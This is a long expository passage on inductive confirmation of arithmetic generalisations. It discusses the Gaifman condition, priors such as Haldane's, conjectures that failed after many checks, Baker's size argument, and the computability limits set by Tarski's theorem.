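A more direct remedy is to reserve some prior probability for the generalisation. The mathematicians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested this soon after Broad's paper, and the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a version in 1932. In its simplest form, the generalisation has a prior of 1/2, and if it is false, all values of θ are equally likely. The first n checks then succeed with probability

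P(E_n) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n+1),

which tends to 1/2, so the Gaifman equation holds with a positive prior. Dividing 1/2 by P(E_n) gives a credence of (n+1)/(n+2) in the generalisation after n successes. Under Laplace's rule this was the probability that the next case succeeds, but here it is the probability that all cases do. The chance that the next case fails is now 1/(n+2)², and these smaller chances have a finite sum.

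For Goldbach's conjecture, Haldane's prior leaves a probability of only about 5 × 10^-19 that the conjecture is false. This figure depends heavily on how often the reasoner expects a false conjecture to hold in individual cases. Wagenmakers and colleagues also consider priors that put more weight on values of θ close to 1 when the generalisation is false. A parameter α controls how strongly they do so, and α = 1 gives Haldane's uniform prior. After n successes, the odds in favour of the generalisation are n/α + 1 times what they were. If α is 10^18, all the successful checks of Goldbach's conjecture multiply the odds by about 3, which raises a credence of 1/2 only to 3/4. The credence still tends to 1 for every α as n grows, but checking up to 4 × 10^18 may not bring it close to 1.

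The reserved probability must go to the generalisation itself, not just to the claim that cases succeed with a long-run frequency of 1. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the difference with primes. The proportion of primes among the first n numbers tends to 0, so "x is not prime" holds with a long-run frequency of 1, even though infinitely many numbers are prime.

Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) considers giving up exact generalisations and confirming only that θ lies in some small interval. "All ravens are black" then either can't be expressed in the language or has no meaning. The loss would be even worse in arithmetic, where a single exception makes a conjecture false. Assigning positive probability to the exact hypothesis solves the problem, but requires deciding which hypotheses should receive it.

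### A prior for every suitable generalisation

Hutter and colleagues avoid this choice by giving some probability to every sentence that is true in at least one separating world. These are the worlds in which, roughly speaking, every generalisation that fails has a counterexample with a name. If the language has countably many symbols, the construction goes as follows:

1. List all the sentences that are true in at least one separating world as χ_1, χ_2, χ_3 and so on.
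2. For each χ_i, choose one separating world in which it is true.
3. Give the world chosen for χ_i the weight 1/(i(i+1)). If the same world comes up more than once, add its weights together.
4. Let the probability of any sentence be the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true.

The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. Each χ_i is true in the world chosen for it, so its probability is at least that world's weight, 1/(i(i+1)). The Gaifman condition holds because only separating worlds have positive weight.

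With this prior, credence in every universal hypothesis that is true in some separating world tends to 1 as its instances are verified. Hutter and colleagues also prove a converse, that any prior that can confirm all these hypotheses must satisfy the Gaifman condition and give each of them positive probability. The probability must be positive because conditioning can't raise a probability of 0. The same requirement applies to every sentence ψ that is true in some separating world, since ψ is equivalent to the universal sentence "for every x, ψ and x = x".

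The converse must also prove the Gaifman equation for a sentence "for every x, φ(x)" that is true in no separating world. Such a sentence is false in some separating world, so it has a named counterexample t there. Hutter and colleagues consider the weaker sentence "for every x, φ(x) or not φ(t)", which is true in that world. The prior can confirm this sentence, so the Gaifman equation holds for it. Subtracting the probability of "not φ(t)" from both sides gives the equation for the original sentence.

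Their raven example shows how easily a less careful prior can fail. Suppose each raven is black with probability 1/2, independently of the others. After any number of black ravens, the next one still has an even chance of being black, whereas under Laplace's rule the reasoner at least learns to predict it. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is 1/2^n, so "all ravens are black" has probability 0, and the reasoner is certain that a raven of another colour exists. The initial probabilities are assigned only to sentences without "every" or "some", yet together they rule out the generalisation. Hutter and colleagues conclude that whoever constructs a prior should take sentences with quantifiers into account from the start, even if the aim is only to predict the next raven.

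The guarantee applies only in the limit. A sentence's position in the list is arbitrary, and the thousandth sentence's prior is guaranteed to be at least only about one in a million, so it may take a great deal of evidence to bring its credence near 1. Garrabrant and colleagues add that no program can approximate the prior.

Hutter and colleagues' logic can state the axioms of arithmetic in finitely many sentences, so a reasoner can condition this prior on them. The Gaifman condition still holds afterwards, so true Π1 sentences of arithmetic have probability 1 before the reasoner checks any instances. Checking instances can gradually raise credence only for generalizations about predicates that the axioms leave open, such as "raven x is black".

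### The argument for the condition

The case for requiring credence in a Π1 sentence to tend to 1 rests on three premises:

1. The sentence is about the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. Its instances cover all of these numbers, so if every instance is true, the sentence is true.
3. A good reasoner generalises, so its credence in the sentence should approach 1 if every check succeeds.

The two premises about numbers support the Gaifman equation. If the sentence is about the ordinary numbers and the instances cover them all, there can be no exception once every instance holds. A reasoner who knows this should assign zero probability to worlds in which all the instances hold and the generalisation fails. Mercier and colleagues add that, because there are infinitely many names but every sentence is finite, taking a limit over longer and longer sentences is a natural way to give quantified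 sentences their probabilities.

These premises don't make the prior positive, however. Someone who follows Laplace's rule can accept both and still give every generalisation probability 0, so the argument also needs the premise that a good reasoner generalises. If that means credence should tend to 1 as checks succeed, the premise implies the Gaifman equation by itself, by the conditioning formula. A weaker premise, that credence should merely rise with successful checks, would permit the prior that levels off at 2/3, though the facts about the numbers make 2/3 look like the wrong limit.

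One objection is that a reasoner may not be able to single out the ordinary numbers. If it knows them only through PA, adding true axioms that a program can recognise won't exclude every nonstandard world, because Gödel's theorem also applies to the extended axioms. A supporter of the condition can reply that people know more about the numbers than the axioms express, because they understand that the numbers are what one reaches from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times.

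A sceptic may answer that "finitely many times" already relies on the idea of an ordinary number, as does the Gaifman equation, in which n ranges over only the ordinary numbers. This is a fair point, but the same doubt applies to much of what the sceptic would want to keep. "PA is consistent" means that no finite string of symbols is a proof of 0 = 1, so someone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning should also doubt that "PA is consistent" has one.

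A reasoner whose credence stops at 2/3 can overpay for a bet. Suppose that, after many successful checks, it considers buying a ticket that pays £1 if some check eventually fails. Its credence that there is an exception is about 1/3, so a price of 33p looks fair. But nearly all of that credence belongs to worlds in which every numbered check succeeds, so the ticket is almost certainly worthless. To avoid overpaying, the reasoner must distinguish "there is an exception" from "some check will fail", although the two are equivalent for the ordinary numbers.

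The mistake never shows in the reasoner's predictions of individual checks, because both priors in the worked example make the next success nearly certain. If the generalisation is true, no one can ever settle the bet on the ticket either, since there is always another case to check. The argument is therefore more persuasive about what an ideal reasoner should believe than about what a limited reasoner needs to predict its next calculations well.

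The condition also conflicts with a strict form of open-mindedness. Together with coherence, it requires probability 0 for "PA is inconsistent", even though PA cannot refute that sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues think a good reasoner should avoid extreme beliefs about mathematics that have no basis in proof. Hutter and colleagues show that giving positive probability to every sentence that is true in some world can conflict with the Gaifman condition, so they require positive probability only for sentences that are true in some separating world. Anyone who defends the condition for arithmetic must hold that knowing what the numbers are can justify certainty in a sentence that the axioms don't prove.

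## Are the cases we can check a fair sample?

Goldbach's conjecture has passed more checks than almost any other open conjecture. Nineteenth-century mathematicians verified it up to 10^4, according to Llorente-Saguer's *GoldbachGPU* (2026). Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi published a distributed computation in 2014 that verified it up to 4 × 10^18, and *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still treats that search as the benchmark.

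Mathematicians tend to be very confident that Goldbach's conjecture is true, only partly because of the number of successful checks. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. An even number n splits into two parts in about n/2 ways. If each part were prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of the other, about n/(2(ln n)²) of these splits would consist of two primes. For n = 4 × 10^18 this is about 10^15 splits, and the chance that no split consists of two primes would be about 1 in e^(10^15). The parts aren't independent, so this is not a proof. Oliveira e Silva's *Goldbach conjecture verification* mentions a conjecture by G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood that gives a more careful estimate.

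The computed counts also tend to rise with n. *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (Paseau 2021) points out that this makes the smallest even numbers the most likely exceptions, and computers have already checked those.

Finite checks can complete a proof. The ternary Goldbach conjecture states that every odd number from 7 onwards is the sum of three primes. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved it for all sufficiently large odd numbers, but an early estimate of "sufficiently large" was 3^(3^15), far too large for any computer to check all the smaller cases. *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30* (2013) confirmed it up to about 8.875 × 10^30. The method uses a sequence of primes spaced closely enough that subtracting one of them from any odd number in the range leaves an even number already known to be the sum of two primes. Harald Helfgott proved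 the conjecture for all larger odd numbers in the same year.

### Conjectures that failed after many successes

In 1919 George Pólya counted the prime factors of each number with repetition, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. He found that, for every n from 2 to 1,500, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, and he conjectured that this always holds. According to the philosopher Alan Baker's *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture fails somewhere below e^832, or about 10^361. Lehman found a specific exception, 906,180,359, in 1960, and Tanaka proved in 1980 that the smallest is 906,150,257.

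The Mertens conjecture also concerns a running total. Each number scores 0 if some prime divides it more than once. Otherwise, it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The conjecture states that for every n above 1, the sum of the scores from 1 to n lies strictly between −√n and √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without finding an exception. Later computations found none up to 10^16, and in 2006 Tadej Kotnik and te Riele could show only that one occurs below e^(1.59 × 10^40).

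A third example compares π(x), the number of primes up to x, with an estimate called the logarithmic integral, li(x). This is essentially the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and li(1,000,000) is about 78,628. The estimate is too high for every x that anyone has checked, up to about 10^19. But Littlewood proved in the 1910s that li(x) − π(x) changes sign, and Paseau gives an upper limit of about 1.4 × 10^316 for the first change.

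Littlewood's theorem helps explain why small numbers are misleading here. The estimate is typically too high by about √x/ln x, but Littlewood showed that fluctuations in the difference keep reaching some fixed multiple of (√x/ln x) × ln ln ln x. The factor ln ln ln x eventually exceeds any bound, so the fluctuations sometimes outweigh the typical excess. But it grows only from about 1.3 at x = 10^19 to about 1.9 at x = 10^316.

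Anyone can invent a statement that first fails at a chosen number, such as "every number is less than 10^30". These three conjectures are more worrying because mathematicians were interested in them for reasons unrelated to where they fail.

### Baker's argument from size

Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, argued that checking cases gives no support at all to a generalisation about all numbers. He called a number minute if people can write it down in ordinary decimal notation, allowing exponents but not exponents of exponents. The argument goes as follows:

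1. Every case that we can feasibly check is a minute number.
2. Infinitely many numbers are not minute, and we can never check any of them.
3. The size of a number makes a difference to its properties.
4. Any sample we can check is therefore biased.
5. So checking cases should carry no weight.

Baker took the idea behind step 3 from the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that a number's position in the series matters in a way that an object's position in space does not. For example, every number between 200 and 300 has at most eight prime factors, counted with repetition, while 10^10 has twenty. Primes and squares also become rarer as numbers grow.

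Baker thought the trouble with generalising in arithmetic was that nobody can check numbers of sufficiently varied size. He didn't think variation alone ruled out generalising, because a scientist facing a varied population can choose a varied sample. He didn't think infinity alone ruled it out either, since scientific laws may also cover infinitely many cases. Heck (2017) raises a similar doubt about Goldbach's conjecture, asking why checks should count as evidence unless there is some reason to expect a small counterexample.

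### How strong is the argument?

Sean Walsh (2014) and Dan Waxman (2017) replied that scientific samples are biased too. All observed ravens were close to us in space and time, yet we reasonably generalise about ravens. Paseau reports that Walsh distinguishes a sample with few members from a sample whose members are each small. Samples of ravens have few members, but the ravens in them aren't especially small, so Baker could say that only arithmetic has the second problem. Baker also answered that closeness to us depends on the observer and has no known effect on how objects behave, whereas size belongs to the number itself and does have known effects. This is a good answer to the analogy, and the li(x) example supports it, but it defends only step 4, the claim that the sample is biased.

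Step 5 is too strong for anyone who learns by conditioning. Any successful check that might have failed raises the credence of a generalisation with a positive prior, so a sceptic can only say that the rise is small. In one of Paseau's examples, credence rises from 0.7 to 0.701 after every "small" number has passed.

Paseau uses this example to test different forms of scepticism. He divides the numbers into blocks, each as long as the block of small numbers, and multiplies together the probabilities that each block passes, given that all earlier ones did. Setting this infinite product equal to the probability of the generalisation is equivalent to the Gaifman equation. If the product is 0.7 and the first block passes with probability 0.7/0.701, at most 248 other blocks can be less likely to pass than the first. A sceptic therefore can't hold that exceptions become more and more likely as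 numbers grow, since the product would then be 0. A sceptic can still consistently spread a little doubt over a great many blocks and regard each one as a poor guide to the rest.

A reasoner can become more confident in a generalisation without learning anything about the unchecked cases. Suppose that case i succeeds with probability (1/2)^(1/3^(i+1)), independently of the others, so that the generalisation starts with a credence of about 0.7071. Paseau calculates that after 10^10 successes the credence is extremely close to 1. But because the cases are independent, these successes don't change the reasoner's beliefs about later cases. Before checking anything, the reasoner was already almost certain that all the cases after the first 10^10 would succeed. The credence rose only because the checks ruled out exceptions among the cases they covered. A reasoner can therefore satisfy the Gaifman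 condition without making the inference that Baker's argument was about, from checked cases to unchecked ones.

Paseau cites several models of a reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic but not of all their consequences, including Gaifman's from 2004. Gaifman requires coherence only for deductions that stay within a limited set of sentences. If the shortest proof of an instance needs sentences outside that set, the reasoner can give the instance a probability below 1 without being incoherent. This explains how a calculation can provide evidence about arithmetic.

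Baker has since withdrawn the argument. In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, he still thinks that small numbers are a biased sample, but now thinks the bias makes them a harder test. If 1,000 professional athletes all fall within a supposed limit on human strength, this supports the limit better than 1,000 people chosen at random would. Baker thinks the numbers up to 1,000 are like the athletes for three reasons:

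- They include a wider mix of important properties than most later stretches of the same length. Beyond 250,000, for example, some stretches of 1,000 numbers contain no squares.
- They include most of the extreme cases, where generalisations often fail. Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, the smallest even number.
- They include many unusual combinations. The only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144.

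Baker adds that mathematicians usually check the smallest numbers in order, even when they could easily test larger ones at random. They also rely on such checks when choosing what to try to prove, and the mathematician Gowers (2023) describes judging the likelihood of unproved statements as a fundamental part of research. Baker claims only that checking small numbers gives some support, and he allows exceptions. Only three perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors) lie below 1,000, so checking that far is weak evidence that all perfect numbers are even. The claim that no number is the sum of two cubes in three different ways first fails at 87,539,319, because larger numbers have more ways to be such a sum.

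The new argument is most convincing when a number would be an exception because of its own unusual properties. It is much less convincing for Pólya's conjecture, the Mertens conjecture or the comparison of li(x) with π(x). Those concern totals over all the numbers up to some point, and the exceptions appear only after a long accumulation, which a varied collection of small numbers cannot replace.

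### The condition sets no rate

Baker's original objection is about the numbers that people can reach. It doesn't refute the Gaifman condition, which is about what happens as n grows without limit, when the sample eventually includes every number and can no longer be biased. But the condition doesn't determine how much any finite number of checks should count, so it leaves the objection unanswered.

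Suppose a generalisation has prior probability c, and the reasoner gives probability q to the first 10^18 checks all succeeding. Conditioning on those successes gives the generalisation probability c/q. Coherence allows q to be anything from c to 1, depending on whether the reasoner expects an exception early or late. The Gaifman condition doesn't narrow this range, because it restricts only the limit. The probability after 10^18 successes can therefore also be anything from c to 1.

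For example, suppose two reasoners both start with a credence of 1/2 in Goldbach's conjecture. Each believes that if the conjecture is false, the first n checks will nevertheless succeed with probability

s/(s + log10(n + 1)),

where s is a positive number that determines how late the first exception is likely to be. One reasoner uses s = 1 and thinks that an exception, if there is one, is as likely as not to be among the first nine cases. The other uses s = 1,000 and thinks the first exception is as likely as not to come after about 10^1000 cases. For both, this probability tends to 0 as n grows, so both satisfy the Gaifman equation. Credence in the conjecture after n successes is

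(s + log10(n + 1))/(2s + log10(n + 1)).

| Successful checks | Credence if s = 1 | Credence if s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10^6 | 0.875 | 0.501 |
| 10^18 | 0.950 | 0.504 |
| 10^316 | 0.997 | 0.568 |
| 10^1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

After 10^18 checks, one reasoner is 95% sure of the conjecture and the other's confidence has hardly changed. Choosing between them requires knowing something about the particular conjecture. For Goldbach's conjecture, the growing number of ways to split an even number into two primes is a reason to expect any exception early. For the conjecture that li(x) always exceeds π(x), Littlewood's theorem is a reason to expect an exception late. Mathematicians' confidence in Goldbach's conjecture is therefore not evidence for the condition, nor is Pólya's conjecture evidence against it.

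Size may matter less for a sentence such as "PA is consistent", whose instances concern possible proofs. Paseau considers the similar claim about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. More than a century of proofs in ZFC has produced no contradiction, but all of these proofs are short enough for people or computers to produce. The number that codes a proof depends on an arbitrary choice of coding, so a low code number is not evidence that the proof is unusual. Length is a more natural measure, though Paseau thinks nobody has yet shown that it matters the way size does for numbers.

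A reasoner might instead distrust one axiom and check all the proofs that avoid it before any that use it. Infinitely many proofs avoid it, so the reasoner would never reach the others, and its credence in consistency might never approach 1. The Gaifman condition doesn't require it to, because the condition's limit is taken along a sequence that reaches every proof after finitely many steps. Paseau proves that rearranging such a sequence doesn't change the infinite product of the probabilities, so the order can affect how quickly credence rises but not its limit.

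## What follows if the condition holds for every sentence of arithmetic?

An assignment that is coherent with PA and satisfies the Gaifman equation for Π1 sentences gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. The equation is also well defined when φ contains quantifiers, as in "for every x, there is a pair of twin primes above x". If an assignment coherent with PA satisfies the equation for every formula, it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Mercier and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3.

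### Climbing the hierarchy of quantifiers

The proof sorts sentences by how often they alternate between "for every" and "there is". Σ1 and Π1 sentences form the first level, and Σ2 and Π2 sentences the second. A Σ3 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z with φ(x, y, z)", its negation is a Π3 sentence, and so on. PA proves every sentence of arithmetic equivalent to one at some level, so it is enough to go through the levels in order:

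1. Sentences that a program can check: PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so coherence gives them probabilities 1 and 0.
2. Σ1 sentences: If "there is an x with φ(x)" is true, PA proves it from an example, and it has probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes every instance, so "φ(0) or ... or φ(n)" has probability 0 for every n. The Gaifman condition then gives the sentence the limit of these zeros, which is 0.
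3. Π1 sentences: Each is the negation of a Σ1 sentence, and P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ).
4. Σ2 sentences: Write the sentence as "there is an x with ψ(x)", where every instance ψ(n) is a Π1 sentence. If it is true, some instance ψ(k) is true and has probability 1 by step 3, so the sentence, which ψ(k) implies, has probability 1 too. If it is false, every ψ(n) has probability 0. A finite disjunction is at most as probable as the sum of its parts, so each disjunction of instances has probability 0, and the Gaifman condition gives the sentence probability 0.
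5. Π2 sentences: Take negations again, then repeat steps 4 and 5 for each higher level.

At every level, coherence alone carries the result up from a true instance to a true "there is" sentence. The Gaifman condition does its work when a "there is" sentence is false. The published proof passes over this for Σ1 sentences, where it appeals only to PA's ability to prove the true ones, but the condition fills the gap. (The theorem's statement also prints a product where additivity needs a sum. The proof uses the sum.)

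Someone whose credences satisfied the condition for both Π1 and Π2 sentences would already be certain whether the twin prime conjecture is true. If it is true, then for each number n, PA can prove "there is a pair of twin primes above n" by finding one. All these instances have probability 1, so the condition gives the conjecture probability 1 too. If the conjecture is false, then for some number k there is no such pair above k. This is a true Π1 sentence, and the condition gives it probability 1 even though PA may be unable to prove it. The instance for k then has probability 0, and so does the conjecture.

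Each Gaifman equation gives weight 0 to the worlds that violate it. Because there are only countably many equations, all these worlds together also have weight 0. Only the true world remains, so it has weight 1, and no evidence from calculation can change this assignment. Fixing the domain to the standard numbers would give the same result immediately. Theorem 3 shows that admitting nonstandard worlds makes no difference as long as the condition holds for every formula.

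### Tarski's theorem

A formula of arithmetic defines a set of numbers if it is true of exactly those numbers. For example, "there is a y with x = y + y" defines the even numbers. Numbers can also code sentences, but the logician Alfred Tarski showed in 1933 that no formula True(x) defines the set of codes of true sentences.

The proof is a version of the liar paradox. Gödel's method for constructing a sentence about its own provability works for any formula, so for any candidate truth predicate True(x), PA proves some sentence L equivalent to "True does not hold of the code of L". If True defined truth, it would hold of the code of L exactly when L was true. But L is true exactly when True does not hold of its code, which is a contradiction.

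If an assignment P satisfies the condition for every formula, then no formula of arithmetic can define P, even approximately. Such a P gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0. Suppose a formula could specify, for each sentence φ, a fraction within 1/4 of P(φ). Then φ would be true exactly when this fraction was above 1/2, so truth in arithmetic would be definable in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

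It follows that no program can compute P. Formulas of arithmetic can describe each step of a program by coding it as a number, so they can define whatever a program can compute. No program can approximate P in the limit either. If a program's successive outputs converged to P, then φ would be true exactly when every output for φ after some stage exceeded 1/2, which would again define truth. Even a machine that could look up whether any given program halts could not compute P, because arithmetic can describe that machine as well.

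### Taking arithmetic as known

Gaifman and Snir noticed this problem in 1982. Their framework assigns probability 1 to truths of pure arithmetic by stipulation. They remark that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability on all sentences. Mercier and colleagues write out the proof as their Theorem 1.

Gaifman and Snir keep the condition and allow uncertainty only about the empirical symbols they add to the language, such as "toss n lands heads". They call a probability definable if some formula defines the values it assigns to basic empirical statements combined using only "and", "or" and "not". By Gaifman's theorem about quantifiers, these values determine all the others. For example, if a coin has chance p of landing heads, the probability that k particular tosses land heads and m others land tails is p^k (1 − p)^m, which a program can compute whenever it can compute p.

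A program can't in general compute all the other probabilities that these values determine. Let A be a sentence of pure arithmetic. For a fair coin, "A, and toss 0 lands heads" has probability 1/2 if A is true and 0 if A is false, so computing this probability is as hard as deciding whether A is true.

Under this assumption, Gaifman and Snir prove that as someone checks more and more of the basic empirical facts, their credence in any hypothesis of the language tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which their prior gives probability 0.

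That exception matters because Tarski's theorem also limits which empirical hypotheses can have positive probability under a definable prior. Let H be the hypothesis that toss n lands heads exactly when n codes a true sentence of arithmetic. A Π2 sentence about the tosses can express H by requiring that they follow the rules for truth, for example that a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. Some sequence of tosses satisfies H, yet Gaifman and Snir prove that every definable prior gives H probability 0. If a definable prior gave H positive probability, the sentence with code n would be true exactly when "H, and toss n lands heads" had positive probability. This would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Someone with a definable prior could therefore watch a sequence satisfying H forever without coming to believe H.

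Mercier and colleagues think this approach gives up too much. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's demands that inductive logic have a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities accessible enough for a learning machine to use. A definable prior only has to be definable on combinations that contain no arithmetic except names for numbers. They think this amounts to going back to Carnap's weak language, even though arithmetic was added to give probabilities to more complex sentences.

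The objection is a little harsh on the framework. If the basic probabilities are computable, Gaifman and Snir show that one formula defines the probabilities of all Σ1 and Π1 sentences, another defines those of all Σ2 and Π2 sentences, and so on, but no single formula can cover all the levels. Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that one could settle for part of the language, but computable priors would then cover only arithmetical sentences with bounded quantifiers, a restriction they call "draconian".

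A more basic difficulty is that the framework can't represent uncertainty about arithmetic itself. It gives Goldbach's conjecture probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, even for a person who has checked many even numbers and doesn't know whether the conjecture holds for the rest.

### Coherent probabilities without the condition

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the condition and ask only for coherence with PA. Their Theorem 5 states that some coherent assignments are limits of computations. The construction, which builds on an observation that the logician Solomon Feferman made in 1960, has three steps:

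1. List all the sentences of arithmetic.
2. Go through the list and accept each sentence, unless PA together with the sentences accepted so far refutes it. In that case, accept its negation.
3. Give the accepted sentences probability 1 and all others probability 0.

A program can't carry out step 2 directly, because it may search forever for a refutation that doesn't exist. But it can give provisional answers, accepting a sentence at stage s unless it has found a refutation among the first s possible proofs. Its answer for the first sentence changes at most once. After that answer has settled, its answer for the second sentence changes at most once more, and so on down the list. The final answers form a world consistent with PA.

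The order of the list can determine which world the construction produces. If the first sentence is "PA is inconsistent", the construction accepts it because PA never refutes it. The two sides of the Gaifman equation for "PA is consistent" are then 0 and 1.

Evidence can't change the probabilities in an assignment that contains only zeros and ones, so Mercier and colleagues also build mixtures. They run the construction from several starting assumptions about empirical predicates and average the results with fixed weights. The same method can represent doubt about arithmetic. For example, one run could start from "PA is consistent", with weight 0.7, and another from "PA is inconsistent", with weight 0.3.

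The world with weight 0.7 in this mixture isn't the true one, because an assignment that a program can approximate never gives the true world positive weight. Suppose it gave the true world weight c > 0. The set of worlds where the first n truths of arithmetic hold shrinks to the true world alone as n grows, so for some n the false worlds in the set have total weight below c. Let S be the conjunction of those n truths. A sentence φ would then be true exactly when P(φ and S) was more than half of P(S). This would again define truth in arithmetic, which is impossible. A reasoner with approximable beliefs can still give high probability to many individual truths.

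### A limit with no known rate

A program that approximates a probability would be more useful if its outputs always approached the limit from below, because each output would then be a lower bound on the probability. Outputs that always approached from above would be similarly useful as upper bounds. Mercier and colleagues argue in their Theorem 6 that no coherent assignment allows either kind of program.

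Their proof extracts a complete and consistent extension of PA from the probabilities. By their Theorem 4, no program can list all the sentences in such an extension, since it could then decide any sentence by waiting for either the sentence or its negation to appear. No program can list all the sentences outside the extension either, because negating them would give a list of the sentences inside.

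Theorem 6 also has a shorter proof. Suppose a program's outputs approached P(φ) from below for every sentence φ. Because P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), subtracting its outputs for "not φ" from 1 would give upper bounds that also converge to P(φ). A program could then compute P(φ) to any accuracy by running until the two bounds were close enough, which is impossible for a coherent assignment. Outputs that approached from above would lead to the same contradiction.

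A computable rate of convergence is impossible for much the same reason. If a program could work out how many stages are enough to come within 1/100 of the limit, within 1/1,000 and so on, it could compute P.

Mercier and colleagues regard this as a serious defect. There is no guarantee at any stage that an output is close to the limit, and no way to tell whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that a probability of this kind is as useless to finite beings as one that arithmetic can't define at all. Using conditional probabilities instead of prior ones doesn't help, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two such limits.

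Statisticians also rely on results about long-run behavior, and the paper doesn't object to that. But a sensible scientist trusts such a result only if the method converges reasonably fast. Large-sample theory provides guarantees about the speed of convergence, and no similar guarantees are available here.

The complaint is convincing if a reasoner has to know the limiting probabilities before it can start to reason. It is less convincing if the outputs along the way are supposed to serve as credences. *Inductive Coherence*, for instance, aims to assign reasonable probabilities to claims about computations that are too demanding to run, and a coherent limit doesn't by itself make the earlier outputs reasonable. Mercier and colleagues end with a similar suggestion that, instead of requiring certainty about every theorem, one could require only that someone who has learned A and "A implies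 B" is certain of B.

### Where a program can still find the truth

Tarski's theorem applies when the condition is imposed on every formula, because the condition then fixes the probabilities of sentences at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. If it is imposed only on Π1 sentences, the true ones must get probability 1, and coherence gives the false ones probability 0. A program can compute these values in the limit by answering "true" for each Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample, and "false" from then on.

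No program can do the same for Π2 sentences. Suppose that a program produced an endless series of guesses, "true" or "false", about each Π2 sentence, and that the guesses always settled on the right answer. Gödel's method would then yield a sentence D that is equivalent to the following claim:

For every x there is a y larger than x such that the program's guess number y about D is "false".

D means that the program guesses "false" about D infinitely often. It is a Π2 sentence because each guess can be checked by running the program. If the guesses settle on "true", the program guesses "false" only finitely often, so D is false. If they settle on "false", D is true, so the program is wrong about D in both cases. The same argument doesn't work for Π1 sentences, because expressing "infinitely often" takes both "for every" and "there is".

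Gaifman and Snir find the same boundary in their framework. When the basic empirical probabilities are computable, a program can approximate the probabilities of all Σ1 and Π1 sentences in the limit, but not those of all Σ2 sentences.

Even when the condition is restricted to Π1 sentences, a coherent assignment must still give a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, including the twin prime conjecture and sentences above it in the hierarchy. The restricted condition requires zero weight on worlds where a true Π1 sentence is false, but it permits weight on worlds where every Π1 sentence has its correct truth value and only higher-level sentences have the wrong one.

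## Can a computable reasoner meet the condition for Π1 sentences alone?

A program can easily become certain of every true Π1 sentence in the limit. Given "for every x, φ(x)", it checks φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. After n successful checks its credence is 1 − 1/(n+2), and after a failure its credence stays at 0. Credence in a true sentence therefore rises from 1/2 through 2/3 and 3/4 towards 1, and credence in a false one rises the same way until the program reaches a counterexample. Haldane's prior leads to the same numbers, but this program computes them from the formula without a prior.

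No program can become certain of every true Π1 sentence if its limiting credences must also be coherent over all the other sentences of arithmetic.

### Questions that a program can settle in the limit

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied procedures of this kind. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered programs that output an endless sequence of guesses. Such a program solves a problem "in the limit" if, from some point on, its guesses are all correct and identical. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, started from a machine that may change its answer any finite number of times and need not indicate when it has finished. Someone who always accepts the machine's latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, but never knows that the current answer is final.

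Putnam showed that such a program can decide exactly the sets of numbers for which one Σ2 formula expresses "n is in the set" and another expresses "n is not in the set". If a program's guesses about n always settle on the right answer, then n is in the set exactly when every guess after some stage is "yes", which a Σ2 formula can express. Similarly, n is not in the set exactly when every guess after some stage is "no".

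For the converse, suppose n is in the set exactly when some number passes a test made up of infinitely many checks, and outside it exactly when some number passes another such test. A program can put the candidates for both tests in one list and always guess the answer that goes with the first candidate it hasn't yet seen fail. Every candidate for the wrong answer eventually fails, so the guesses settle on the right one.

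Putnam also proved that a program can decide a set with a fixed limit on its changes of mind exactly when the set can be built from Σ1 sets using "and", "or" and "not". A single Π1 sentence needs at most one change, from "true" to "false", and a combination of five Π1 sentences needs at most five. A program can therefore find the truth value of every such combination in the limit. Since these are the actual truth values, they are coherent with one another. If the reasoner assigns probabilities only to these combinations, it can be computable, coherent in the limit and certain of every true Π1 sentence.

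### What the simple rule leaves out

Before the limit, the rule can give absurd combinations of credences. For example, a program might compute the 10^100th digit of π and then answer "even" or "odd". "The program never answers 'even'" and "the program never answers 'odd'" are both Π1 sentences, and exactly one of them is true. But while the program is still running, the rule gives both sentences the same credence, which is above 0.99 after a hundred checks. Garrabrant and colleagues think that once a good reasoner realises that two claims exclude each other, its credences in them should add up to at most 1, even if it can't yet tell which claim is false.

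A more careful rule could avoid this example, but the rule also does not assign a credence to the twin prime conjecture or any other sentence of the second level. Keeping all these credences at 1/2 would be incoherent. For example, if there are no twin primes above some number k, the rule eventually assigns probability 1 to "there are no twin primes above k". That sentence implies that the conjecture is false, so a coherent reasoner would then have to give the conjecture probability 0.

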